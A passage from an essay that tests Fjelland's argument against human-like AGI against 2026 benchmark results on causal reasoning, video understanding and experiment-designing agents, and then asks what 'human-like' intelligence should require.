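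These results support Fjelland's complaint about unreliability, but not his claim that the unreliability is permanent. Kelly and colleagues based their questions on ones that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the scores do not measure how often models fail in ordinary use. The questions were also new, so the results are some evidence against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction about unfamiliar material, although new questions can still resemble old ones.

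Only eight of the 544 questions test causal and counterfactual reasoning. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) describes a test that includes much more of this reasoning. Elorian, an AI company, wrote the test's 522 questions about images and short videos with the data company Scale AI. On questions about what happened before a scene or what will happen next, people scored 97.0% and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 58.2%. In one example, horses pull a plough and the question is whether the chains are bearing its weight. The chains are taut, so they are bearing it, but three leading models answered on all three attempts that the chains hung slack.

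A model that sees a taut chain as slack makes an error of perception before it starts to reason about causes. Pearl and Mackenzie's mini-Turing test leaves out perception for this reason, so low scores on HSS don't show that models would fail it. The scores still point to a large gap in the kind of everyday understanding that interests Fjelland, although the gap has been shrinking. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 38.6% on the same questions.

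Fjelland claimed that computers cannot acquire causal knowledge because they cannot intervene. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes a study that bears on this claim. An agent receives a sample of an unknown material, the result of one heating experiment, and a simulator that may be wrong about the physics. It can design four more experiments, and then must report how the sample conducts and stores heat and predict a measurement it is not allowed to make. When the simulator lacked some of the real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at default settings. An agent that succeeds chooses interventions, observes the outcomes and corrects for a false model, without handling the sample.

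Being able to intervene does not make an agent a good researcher. In July 2026, AI agents could do the engineering involved in AI research but still struggled with other critical parts of the work. A second model, running in different software, failed in the same ways. Writing and running code is already a form of intervention, so the agents' difficulties probably have another cause.

### What "human-like" requires

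None of these results settles whether AGI is impossible in principle, because that depends on what makes an intelligence human-like. If the standard is the range of things a machine can do, new abilities are evidence against Fjelland's claim and persistent failures are evidence for it, though no failure can show that machines will never succeed. If the standard is having lived a human life, a computer could match people at every task and still not qualify. Evidence about performance then couldn't refute the claim, but the claim would also be much less surprising.

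According to Daily Philosophy's *The Myth of Thinking Machines*, four other critics (Muñoz, Bernacer, Noë and Thompson) argue that AI will never reach human-level intelligence because human intelligence has a biological foundation. Fjelland cannot simply adopt their argument, because he does not require human-like AI to be identical to human intelligence.

Fjelland could take human-like intelligence to mean the ability to manage unfamiliar everyday situations among other people. Tan and Jaiswal's robot would be a test of that ability. If it succeeded for years in homes and streets, Fjelland could still hold that intelligence requires being in the world, but he would have to admit either that a computer was now in the world or that this one had managed those situations without being in it.
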